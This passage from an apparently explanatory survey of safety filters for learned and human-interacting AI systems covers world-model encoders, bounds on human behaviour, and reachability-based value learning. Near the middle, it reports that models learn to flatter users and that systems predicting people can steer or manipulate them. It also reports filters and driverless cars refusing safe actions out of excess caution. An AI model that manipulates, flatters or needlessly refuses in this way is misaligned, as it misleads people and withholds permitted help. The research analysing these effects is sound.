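Both problems have partial remedies. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images too. Its fallback policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures. The model had learned that lifting cools the wax, but not how to estimate the wax's temperature, because colour images reveal little about it.

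A calibrated filter that lacks information compensates by refusing safe actions. For the rice, the acceptable spill probability was lowered until the filter would miss about 12% of spills. The colour-only filter then let the robot spill from a full bottle in 14% of trials, the same as the filter with touch. But with an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, it permitted the movement in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

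In some systems no calibration can compensate for information the encoder drops. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a system of two variables. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, which grows exponentially without affecting x₁. Safety is defined as 1 − x₁ − x₂, and x₁ stays at zero. If x₂ starts at zero, the system stays safe. If x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1eᵗ, with t in seconds, safety turns negative after 2.3 seconds. The latent state stays at zero in both cases, and the world model predicts it without error. No monitor that receives only latent states and actions, including Cao and Bansal's check on prediction error, can therefore tell the two cases apart.

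If the hidden variable decays on its own, a barrier function on the latent state can certify the real system, provided that it keeps two extra margins. One covers the world model's error. The other, which Mootz and colleagues call the fibre defect, covers how much true safety can vary among physical states that share a latent state.

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state, which is usually unavailable for a robot that works from images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* instead counts recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous by its outcome. The study groups similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a hazardous action only by refusing every safe action in the same cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in cells containing a hazardous action. If 270 of 900 safe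 actions do, the overlap is 30%, and such a filter must refuse at least those 270 to refuse every recorded hazardous action. It refuses no other safe actions if it refuses only the cells that contain a hazardous action.

The researchers used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter. The first design trains a classifier on the latent state of an unchanged world model. The joint design adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The separate design leaves the world model unchanged and trains a second encoder on the labels only. The researchers tested the filters on a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoders received images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images showed the block. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked. All three filters were calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards.

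| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Joint training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of reachable goals, but nearly half of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. The separate encoder reduced that share to about 7%. The other two filters had slightly fewer contacts, largely because they stopped the ball in most runs.

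The column for block hazards shows that an overall guarantee can hide a high error rate for one type of hazard. The classifier on the world model accepted 1.8% of all hazards, in line with its calibration, but 15% of those caused by the block. The block was in the images, but the encoder had learned to predict the next latent state and had discarded the information about the block. Adding the labels to the encoder's training changed little.

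Having the information in the state is also not enough. With the full state as input, including the block's position, the same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. That encoder probably helps by arranging the information in a form that a small classifier can use. The results come from one maze and one world model. The overlap depends on the number of cells, so it can only be used to compare encoders at the same resolution.

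### Finding the faults before deployment

A builder can first check whether the sensors provide the necessary information. Kim and colleagues encode observations from recordings not used to train the world model, train a simple linear classifier to predict the safety label, and estimate how much the observations reduce uncertainty about the label. For the wax, colour images reduced this uncertainty by 22% and infrared images by 80%. The classifier's accuracy, 87% with colour and 97% with infrared, understates this difference.

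Even if the sensors are adequate, the encoder may discard what they record. The maze study tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, chosen so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model produced the same output for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of pairs. This kind of fault calls for a different encoder, but if the observations are identical, only another sensor will help. A builder can compute the overlap from existing labelled recordings, without staging scenes.

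Kim and colleagues tested the predictions by giving the world model three steps of a recording and the next 16 actions, then comparing the predicted safety labels with the recorded ones. In 15% of all cases, the colour-only wax model predicted overheating that did not occur, including one where the robot was lifting the pan. These false alarms probably explain why its fallback policy so often left the pan on the hotplate.

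Missing data are harder to test for, because the builder has to produce situations that the training set lacks. The builder can leave a known type of failure out of training and check whether the uncertainty score rises on that failure, as Seo and colleagues did with the car. The builder can also change the speed, the objects or the camera delay, and record the uncertainty score alongside the prediction error. If the error rises while the score stays flat, the score will not protect the system against that change.

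All these tests depend on labels from a better source than the filter's own sensors. Kim and colleagues used the infrared camera to label overheated wax, and the maze study used the simulator to label contacts with the block. Labelling the wax from colour images alone would have captured only the overheating visible in them.

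## Setting bounds on what people may do next

The next state of a human-AI system depends partly on what the person does, which the filter cannot control. Designers therefore have to decide which human actions the filter must account for. If they leave out something people really do, the filter will permit dangerous AI actions, but if they include everything a person could physically do, the filter may not be able to permit any action.

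### Three states and a bound

Bajcsy and Fisac describe the interaction between a person and an AI system using three states. The world state covers external facts, such as which bowl is in the microwave or how much money is in an account. The human's internal state consists of the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal state is its latent state. At each step the person and the AI system both act, and all three states can change. A person's action can be a typed message, a thumbs-down or an online purchase.

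The AI system has direct access only to its own internal state, so it can't be certain of the person's internal state or the state of the world. For example, if a child hasn't mentioned what a bowl is made of, it may be metal or ceramic. The predictive action bound is the set of actions the person might take next, given the AI system's internal state, so it can change as the conversation goes on. The widest bound contains every action open to a person. A narrower one might exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful.

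The safe set then contains every internal state z from which

there is an AI policy such that, for all allowed human policies and all times t ≥ 0, the state z_t stays outside the failure set.

The AI policy comes first in these conditions, so a single policy has to work for everyone the bound allows. If the human policy came first, each kind of person could have a separate AI policy, but choosing the right one would require knowing the kind of person in advance. A single policy can still respond to people, for example by asking a question and acting on the answer.

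Bajcsy and Fisac compute this set by solving a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over allowed human policies, min over times t, of the margin at z_t.

The second player is a virtual adversary that always picks whichever allowed action brings the system closest to failure. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero.

The worst case is often not the most likely one. Suppose 98 children in 100 would pick a ceramic bowl and two would pick a metal one. A filter that relied on the most likely choice would let the chatbot recommend any bowl, and two children in 100 would microwave metal. The adversary picks the metal bowl because probability doesn't matter once an action is inside the bound. This doesn't mean the designers suspect the child of malice, since a careless child could also put the metal bowl in the microwave.

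Bajcsy and Fisac's equation for computing V assumes the worst human action but averages over what the AI system might observe next. If the next observation has a 90% chance of leading to a value of +1 and a 10% chance of leading to −1, the average is +0.8 and the action passes. To guard against the unlikely observation as well, a designer would have to replace the average with a minimum.

### The microwave dialogue

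In Bajcsy and Fisac's example of a child preparing food, the filter replaces "take a bowl" with advice to take a microwave-safe one. The table adds two cases in which the sentence stays the same and only the bound on what the person may do next changes.

| Chatbot's proposal | Bowls the child may use | Worst allowed outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take a bowl" | Any bowl in the kitchen | Metal in the microwave | Reject |
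| "Take a bowl" | Any except metal, because the child is assumed to know the danger | No harm | Permit |
| "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | Only suitable bowls, because the child is assumed to heed the advice | No harm | Permit |
| "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | Any bowl, because the child may ignore or misunderstand the advice | Metal in the microwave | Reject |

In both pairs, the bound on what the person may do next determines whether the filter accepts the chatbot's message. The rejections also assume that the child might start the microwave before the chatbot's next message. If the chatbot were certain to have a chance to ask what the bowl was made of before then, "take a bowl" would still leave a way to avoid failure.

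If the bound allows people to do anything, the child could microwave a metal bowl whatever the chatbot says. No reply is then safe, not even a refusal, so the conversation starts outside the safe set. A useful filter therefore has to assume that people won't do certain things.

Excluding reckless behaviour is a reasonable assumption, but it means that warnings strongly affect which actions the bound includes. Once the chatbot has said that metal can cause a fire, its internal state may represent the child as aware of the danger, and the bound then excludes the child using the metal bowl. A fallback policy trained with this bound could learn to attach warnings to everything, since each warning leaves the adversary with fewer options. However, the chatbot can only infer whether the child read and understood the warning.

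### The operational design domain

The operational design domain includes assumptions about behaviour as well as physical conditions. Bajcsy and Fisac note that, for collision avoidance between aircraft, it limits the thrust and angle of attack each aircraft can use. Engineers can derive a thrust limit from the engine, but they have much less information for setting limits on what a person will do. The theorem about human-AI filters covers only people who stay within those limits.

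The size of the bound can greatly change a filter's behaviour. Suppose the car from the braking example is following a human driver, both at 30 m/s. The filter checks whether its car could hold speed for half a second and then brake at 8 m/s² without a collision.

| Hardest braking the filter allows for in the car ahead | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1 m |
| 8 m/s² | 15 m |
| Instant stop, as in a crash | 71.25 m |

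At a gap of 30 m, the filter would brake under the last assumption and do nothing under the other two. Bajcsy and Fisac write that engineers without good models of people have usually chosen rigidly pessimistic assumptions, which make automated systems too cautious even in ordinary interactions. Researchers have tried to narrow the bound with hand-written rules, learned predictions and simulated people.

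### Writing the assumptions by hand

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that drivers try to avoid accidents. The designer specifies a set of backup actions for the human driver, such as braking at or above a certain rate while steering in any direction. As long as drivers can guarantee their own safety, the filter assumes that they may choose any action that preserves it. When they can't, it assumes that they will take one of the backup actions. The designer also picks a backup action for the robot car that other drivers should expect, such as gentle braking.

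Before permitting an action, the filter computes a region containing every state that could follow if the robot car and the other driver then used their backup actions. It permits the action if the whole region is free of collisions and both cars end at a standstill. At a simulated junction, the robot went first when the other driver could prevent a collision by braking slightly, and otherwise let the other driver pass. It avoided accidents with simulated drivers and with people driving by keyboard, even when its task policy ignored the other car.

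Inala and colleagues call this guarantee "safety modulo fault", because it doesn't cover people who behave differently from the model, such as a driver who fails to brake while looking at a phone. The approach suits driving because most people brake when they see a collision coming. For investing, it is much harder to identify something that most people do just before a ruinous decision.

A designer could instead list every action the robot car may take, as in an approach called responsibility-sensitive safety. Inala and colleagues object that its published rules formally cover only a few situations, such as changing lanes.

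### Learning the bound from movement

People's movements also depend on what the robot does. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses this dependence to narrow the bound. In its simulation, a robot arm and a human arm each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles, and neither is given the other's target. The simulated person prefers a different type of object from the robot's and may switch to avoid a clash.

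SLIDE uses a prediction model that takes the robot's plan for the next two seconds and produces several possible human movements for the next second, each with a probability. It discards the unlikely movements and bounds the torque at each joint by the lowest and highest values among the rest. On average, the bound covered about 40% of the torque range available to the human arm, compared with just over 60% for a model that did not receive the robot's plan. SLIDE's bound widened to about 64% when the person was changing goals.

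SLIDE's policy handles both the task and safety rather than acting as a separate filter, but it was trained in the same kind of game against an adversary. The researchers ran each policy in 1,000 trials.

| What the policy assumes about the human arm | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no safety measure | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Any torque it can produce | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
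| Predicted torques, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Predicted torques, given the robot's plan (SLIDE) | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE finished about a quarter faster than the worst-case policy. It had 19 collisions and the worst-case policy had 14, a difference small enough to be chance. Collisions could become more common when the person no longer matched the training data. They doubled to 3.8% with a simulated person who always reached for whatever the robot seemed to want, but stayed at 1.8% with a stubborn one who never changed goals. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case policy when predictions are poor. Programs generated both the training data and the test behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would react.

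### Simulating people's replies

In a conversation, a designer has to bound what people might say, with no physical limit to start from. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest giving a language model the operational design domain and asking it for varied replies a person might give. Sampling can miss rare replies even if the model simulates people perfectly. If one person in 100 would give a certain reply, 100 samples will miss it 37% of the time. More samples help only if the model sometimes produces that reply.

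Language models that simulate people may well leave out some of their difficult behaviour. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and shop tasks with 31 language-model simulators. Both dealt with the same customer-service agent. The simulators were more polite, offered more information at the start and pushed back less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

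More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. A prompt based on the researchers' findings moved some of GPT-5-mini's habits closer to people's, but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies that found LLM user simulators too predictable and cooperative.

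Zhou and colleagues measured typical behaviour, whereas a bound must cover the full range, and a designer can explicitly prompt a simulator for hostile or confused replies. The study's participants were also playing a role. Even so, a simulator that rarely expresses impatience is a poor source of the replies on which safety may depend, and a filter built on it would seem safer in simulation than it is with people.

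### When people take advantage of caution

A wide bound prepares the machine for almost anything, but it may be less safe than it seems because people can learn that the machine always gives way. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni et al., 2022) models how this might change the risk over time.

In each encounter, a human driver and an automated car both choose to be cautious or aggressive, and each gets a higher reward by doing the opposite of the other. Over many encounters, drivers shift towards whichever choice has brought higher rewards. The rewards leave out the risk of a rare crash, because drivers have too few crashes to learn from and those who do crash may stop driving. Under these assumptions, the researchers prove that if the car is always cautious, the share of cautious drivers falls to zero.

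The researchers calculated rewards and risks by simulating two cars on a narrow road with gravel at the sides. A cautious car that meets an aggressive driver has to move onto the gravel to keep its distance. Different settings represented four types of interaction, and they gave a driving example of each.

| Example | Crash risk, both cautious | Driver aggressive, car cautious | Both aggressive |
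|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with stop signs | 0.078% | 0.109% | 0.147% |
| Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.147% | 0.134% | 0.172% |
| Lane change | 0.058% | 0.073% | 0.150% |
| Lane change at high speed | 0.057% | 0.044% | 0.077% |

As drivers learn to exploit the cautious car, the risk changes from the value in the column for two cautious parties to the value in the column for an aggressive driver. It rises by 40% at the junction and by 26% in the ordinary lane change. In the other two examples it falls, either because deciding quickly who goes first shortens the time in danger or because slowing down in fast traffic is itself dangerous.

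Zhang and colleagues propose limiting how often the car yields so that caution remains worthwhile for drivers. Given the rewards for the junction, the limit is about 74% of encounters. Below that, cautious drivers do better than aggressive ones, and drivers become more cautious. When all drivers are cautious and the car yields at the limit, the crash risk is about 0.086%, lower than the 0.109% that results from always yielding. The car would then be aggressive in about one encounter in four, even though every driver it met was cautious.

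This is consistent with the guarantee of a worst-case filter, which still holds when every driver becomes aggressive if the bound includes aggressive drivers. The simulated cars crash because random disturbances can push them off course and because driving on gravel is risky, and no guarantee covers those risks. Exploitation matters in practice because it brings a machine more often into situations where small errors in its assumptions can cause a crash. The model is also very simple, since drivers have only two options and can't change their minds during an encounter. The researchers tested it only in simulation.

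Some experiments with people support the basic idea. In an online driving task described in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), people who took the right of way from a self-driving car did so again much less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated vehicle, which the experimenters attributed to the vehicle's defensive driving.

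The effect also depends on how the machine behaves and who interacts with it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people who knew they were playing games with language-model agents cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but less with selfish agents or agents designed to be cooperative. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people exploit artificial agents in some cultures but not in others.

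Stopping can be a dangerous fallback even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and found that when the cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. One stopped in a motorway lane because it was not qualified to drive there, and a driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck. Even so, by Waymo's own estimate, its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities.

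### Predicting people and manipulating them

A system that can predict people's reactions can also choose actions to produce particular reactions. Bajcsy and Fisac worry that malicious or reckless developers could use their methods to build systems that manipulate people's decisions. They note that current models already learn to flatter users, because flattering responses get good ratings. A system that planned further ahead could steer people over many conversations towards choices that benefit a third party.

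Their main reply is that a safety filter accounts for every plausible reaction without needing to rank them by likelihood. Such predictions are less useful to a manipulator, who wants to know what will probably work. Large prediction sets also cover people whose behaviour is rare in the training data. A secure filter that unauthorised people can't remove could also help to detect and limit manipulation by the rest of the system, although this would need standards and regulatory oversight.

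The reply works best when the bound is wide. To make a filter less cautious, designers narrow the bound with predictions of how people react, and a manipulator needs the same predictions. Pandya and colleagues designed SLIDE to influence people. In one run, the robot reached for a bottle so that the simulated person would switch to a mug and move out of the robot's way. This is harmless at a table, and people do the same to each other. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) analysed robots that exploit people's trust to pursue their own objectives more efficiently. Zhang and colleagues' car also chooses how often to yield in order to change how drivers behave.

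A fallback policy could also manipulate people for the sake of safety. The game does not penalize frightening a child away from the kitchen if doing so prevents a fire. Designers can add manipulation to the failure set, but they would need labelled examples, and people are unlikely to report manipulation that has worked on them.

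## Computing the safe set and the fallback policy

Once a designer has fixed the margin, the state, the predictive model and the bound on people's actions, what remains is to compute which states are safe. When only the system itself acts, the safety value function is

V(s) = max over policies, min over times t ≥ 0, of ℓ(s_t),

where ℓ is the margin function and s_t is the state t steps after s. A policy's score is the smallest margin it ever reaches, and V(s) is the best score that any policy can get from s. As in the human-AI game, the safe set contains the states where V is at least zero, and a virtual adversary chooses for any people or disturbances involved.

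Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a policy by adding up rewards over time. Suppose one route gives a car margins of 9, 9, −1 and 9 m over four steps, where the negative margin is a collision, and another gives 3 m throughout. The sums are 26 and 12, so a learner that adds up margins picks the first route. The safety value function uses the smallest margin on each route, −1 and 3, so it ranks the second route higher. A large penalty for collisions would also reverse the learner's choice, but the total would not show how close the car came to one. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) considered such additive scores unsuitable for reasoning about safety in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*.

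The smallest margin on a trajectory occurs either now or later. No decision can change the present margin, so the best policy is the one that keeps the smallest later margin as large as possible. This gives a one-step recursion:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. With an adversary, the second term becomes the maximum over the system's actions of the minimum over the adversary's. A designer can now compare next actions instead of entire futures, provided that the values of the next states are known.

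### A shopping cart worked by hand

In this hypothetical example, a cart holds items costing $22, $20, $14, $12, $9 and $8, for a total of $85. The total must be at most $50 at checkout, and a shopping agent can remove two more items before then. Because failure counts only at checkout, the recursion uses the margin only at that point. Before then, each cart's value equals the value of the best cart that can follow it.

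The calculation starts at checkout and works backwards. A cart's value at checkout is $50 minus its total. With one removal left, the best choice is to remove the most expensive remaining item. The values of carts with one removal left then determine the value of each possible first removal.

| First removal | Bill afterwards | Best second removal | Final bill | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | $63 | $20 | $43 | +7 |
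| $20 | $65 | $22 | $43 | +7 |
| $14 | $71 | $22 | $49 | +1 |
| $12 | $73 | $22 | $51 | −1 |
| $9 | $76 | $22 | $54 | −4 |
| $8 | $77 | $22 | $55 | −5 |

A filter that uses this table permits the agent to remove the $22, $20 or $14 item and rejects the other three removals. Every removal lowers the bill but leaves it above $50, so checking the current bill alone would not show which removals to permit. Removing the $12 item is a mistake because it uses up a removal that the agent needs for a more expensive item.

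The same table supplies the fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state. It removes the $22 and $20 items, in either order. The fallback would never remove the $14 item first, but the filter permits this because the agent can still meet the limit. Of the five removals then possible, only removing the $22 item meets the limit, so the fallback removes that item.

The recursion also saves computation, because removing the same items in a different order leads to the same cart. In the shopping test of Pandya and colleagues, a cart can hold ten items and the agent can remove five. There are 30,240 ordered sequences of five removals, but they pass through only 638 different carts, and the recursion computes each cart's value once.

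### Why grids run out of room

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so engineers store V at the points of a grid. They first set V equal to the margin everywhere, then apply the recursion at every point. Each pass extends the calculation one step further into the future, and the engineers stop when the values no longer change.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) compares its method with a grid of 101 points per variable on a three-variable problem. The table shows how such a grid's memory use grows, assuming 8 bytes per point.

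| Variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8 MB |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 GB |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 TB |
| 9 | 1.09 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 million TB |

A coarser grid uses less memory but is less accurate. With 11 points per variable, a grid over nine variables has only 2.4 billion points. But if one variable is position along 100 m of road, its points are 10 m apart, while in the braking example only 3.75 m separated a safe command from a crash. Bansal and Tomlin report that attempts to handle seven variables with very coarse grids quickly accumulated numerical errors.

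A latent state has too many dimensions for even the coarsest grid. The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built for the bag of sweets used latent states of 256 × 384 numbers. Even with only two points for each number, the number of grid points would have nearly 30,000 digits.

### Learning the value with a discount

Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V for any state. The learner tries actions in a simulator or in futures predicted by a world model. After each step, it moves its estimate for the old state towards the right-hand side of the recursion, which it computes from its estimate for the new state. This is called temporal-difference learning, and with the plain recursion it can converge to a wrong estimate of V.

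For a parked car that has 5 m of clearance and can only stay parked, the recursion becomes V = min{5, V}. The true value is 5, but −3 also satisfies the equation. A network's initial values are arbitrary, so if it starts at −3, training has no error to correct. The grid calculation avoids this problem because it starts from the margin and only lowers the values.

As the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the guarantee that temporal-difference learning converges requires an update that is a contraction. If two learners start with different estimates, a contraction shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a fixed factor each time, so both approach the same answer. The plain recursion can leave the difference unchanged, as it does for the parked car. Fisac and colleagues used a version with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

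V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends immediately and the current margin is the final score. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, an estimate of −3 rises to −2.2, then to −1.48. Each update shrinks the distance to 5, which is now the only solution, by a tenth. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same defect and remedy for the recursion with an adversary.

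The discount also changes the safety value. Suppose a car has 10 m of clearance now but, whatever it does, will be at −1 m one step later and stay there. Its true safety value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = +0.1, so a filter would treat the car as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.89, which is correctly negative. But if the clearance stays at 10 m until a failure ten steps away, the value is positive even with γ = 0.99.

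In this formula the discounted value is never lower than the true one, so any distortion makes the filter more permissive. Designers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training. This slows learning. The parked car's estimate takes 5 updates to turn positive with γ = 0.9 and 47 with γ = 0.99. Some later work looks for recursions that avoid this trade-off. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), for example, constructs one that is a contraction and still identifies the correct set of states.

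Fisac and colleagues checked values learned with the discounted recursion against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than grid-based methods can handle.

Learning from one step at a time can also accumulate errors. If a robot falls 50 steps after a stumble, information about the fall has to pass back through 50 estimates, each of which can add error. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a random number of steps for each training example, about 100 on average before capping, and takes the worst margin over those steps. It includes the network's estimate for the last state only with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. That probability makes the update a contraction, so the method can use a longer horizon for accuracy without losing stability.

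Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, which had to keep its balance on flat ground, slopes and stairs, and to avoid moving obstacles. The learned values located the boundary of the safe set and estimated the margins more accurately than a discounted one-step method. The researchers took the reference labels from recordings of limited length and assumed that a robot still safe at the end of a recording would remain safe, which they acknowledge can bias the labels.

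### Training a network on the equation itself

When the equations of motion are known, a network can learn the value function without trial and error. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation. At any moment, either the present margin is the worst that will occur, so V equals ℓ, or the worst is still to come, and V stays constant while both sides act optimally. Bansal and Tomlin's method, DeepReach, evaluates a network at random states and times and adjusts it to reduce how far its output violates this equation. Correct values have to be supplied only at the end of the time horizon, where V equals the margin. Training begins there and gradually moves to earlier times.

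The equation and the optimal safety action both depend on the slopes of V. Most networks are built from straight-line pieces and represent slopes poorly. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead, which reduced the error about tenfold on their three-variable test.

| Problem | Variables | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle chases another, relative positions | 3 | 16 hours | 0.43% error in the volume of the unsafe region |
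| The same chase, each vehicle's position separately | 6 | 17 hours | About as accurate as with 3 variables |
| One vehicle chases two others | 9 | 20 hours | Found dangers that checking pairs misses |
| Two cars pass a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 hours | Steered both cars clear in the examples shown |

Going from three variables to six would multiply the number of grid points by about a million, but it added only an hour to DeepReach's training. The comparison slightly overstates how well the method scales, because both versions describe the same chase and have equally complicated value functions. Bansal and Tomlin argue that the computation required depends on how complicated the function is, and they don't expect DeepReach to overcome the growth in computation with dimension in general.

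Splitting a large problem into small ones can miss unsafe states, as the chase with three vehicles shows. The usual shortcut computes the unsafe states for each pair of vehicles and combines them. But a manoeuvre that saves one vehicle from its pursuer may put it in the path of the other vehicle being chased. The network found starting positions from which the pursuer could force the two vehicles it is chasing to collide with each other, and the pairwise calculation classified these positions as safe.

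The nine- and ten-variable results had no exact solution to be checked against. Bansal and Tomlin also point out that a trained network will inevitably make errors, which makes theoretical safety guarantees difficult. The method needs equations for how every variable changes, and nobody can write those down for a conversation or a web shop.

### Playing against a learned adversary

Reinforcement learning can work without such equations, but the adversary then has to be learned as well. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains the fallback policy against an opponent over many simulated games. The opponent controls the disturbances within limits set by the designer. A third network, the critic, learns the safety value from the recorded moves using the recursion with an adversary. Training then adjusts the fallback policy to raise the critic's estimate and the opponent to lower it.

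This kind of training can cycle. If the opponent always pushes a robot from the left, the fallback policy may learn to lean left, and then fall when the opponent switches sides. *ISAACS* has two remedies, which *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) summarises. The opponent and the critic update more often than the fallback policy, so the policy faces an opponent that has nearly adapted to it. The fallback policy also plays against a leaderboard of past opponents, which keeps it from forgetting how to handle old attacks.

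A weak opponent makes dangerous states look safe, so Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac treat the trained policy as untrusted and check it while the system is running. Like other predictive filters, theirs simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. It then computes a region around the predicted path that contains every state the permitted disturbances could produce. If any part of that region touches an obstacle, the action fails the check. A poorly trained fallback therefore leads to more interventions, but the guarantee still holds as long as real disturbances stay within the assumed limits. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac evaluated the filter on an autonomous car and tested it against the worst mismatch between model and reality that their assumptions allowed. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) had earlier applied the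 idea of supervising an untrusted policy to tasks where the system must also reach a goal.

Training a fallback policy against an adversary may not converge. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its training method converges to a minimax equilibrium, where the fallback policy does as well as it can against the opponent's best attack. The proof holds only if training starts close enough to such an equilibrium. *MAGICS* policies outperformed earlier learned ones in tests that included a real four-legged robot with 36 state variables. *Modeling Latent Disturbances* uses the same kind of adversarial training inside a learned world model, for systems whose dynamics and disturbances are hard to specify by hand. Its adversary can find only the dangers that the world model represents.

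### The safe set of a particular fallback

The safety value function V describes the best possible fallback, but a filter has to use the one it has. For a given fallback policy, the value of a state is the smallest margin the system reaches when it follows that policy from there. This value is at most V, so the states that the policy can keep safe form a subset of the maximal safe set. Bajcsy and Fisac call this subset the fallback-safe set. Their theorem about human-AI filters holds for any fallback, however poor, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that fallback will succeed. With a poor fallback, the filter has to intervene more often because it must keep the system inside a smaller set.

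Suppose the shopping agent's fallback removes the item at the top of the page, and the page lists the $20 item first and the $22 item second. This works from the full cart, because the fallback removes both items and leaves a bill of $43. But if the agent removes the $14 item first, the fallback then removes only the $20 item, and the bill comes to $51. A filter built on this fallback must therefore reject the $14 removal, although a better fallback would have made it safe.

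Improving the fallback policy enlarges the safe set. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) does this by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The paper proves that the safe set converges steadily to the largest set in which any policy could keep the system under the worst disturbance. In experiments on classic control tasks, the method never violated the constraints, even against learned worst-case disturbances. The proof covers exact policy iteration, so the guarantee may not hold when a neural network only approximates each step.

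A designer may also accept a smaller safe set because its fallback is easier to check. Full braking is simple enough to verify on a test track. A learned policy that swerves through gaps in traffic could keep the car safe in more states, but it would need far more testing.

### When the learned value is wrong

An error in the learned value is most likely to change the filter's decision when the true value is close to zero. If the network gives +4 instead of +7 for removing the $22 item, the filter still permits the removal. If it overestimates the $12 removal by $2, the score becomes +1, the filter permits the removal, and the agent can no longer meet the budget. If it underestimates the $14 removal by $2, the filter rejects a safe action. Requiring a score somewhat above zero makes the filter permit fewer unsafe actions but reject more safe ones.

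Besides the discount and weak opponents, the recursion itself causes overestimates, because it takes the highest value among the available actions and so tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose three actions are all worth −1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. There is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one estimate is +1, and the recursion then passes that error on to earlier states. An adversary's choice of the lowest estimate has the opposite effect, so a learned value can also be too pessimistic.

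The monitor can also err by using a score that is correct for a different fallback. If a designer combines the table of cart values with the fallback that removes items from the top of the page, the monitor gives the $14 removal a score of +1 and permits it. The fallback then removes the $20 item and the bill ends at $51. Each part works as designed, but the table's values are based on removing the $22 item next.

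Pandya and colleagues found a mismatch between monitor and fallback in their driving simulation, in which a language model steers a car around obstacles. One recovery policy, trained with help from a near-ideal safety filter, reached the goal safely in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way, compared with 77% for their own guardrail, ReGuard. But when they used it as the fallback for a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a collision, it hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor activated it too late. ReGuard learns its monitor and fallback together, so the monitor's score is meant to reflect what its own fallback can still do.

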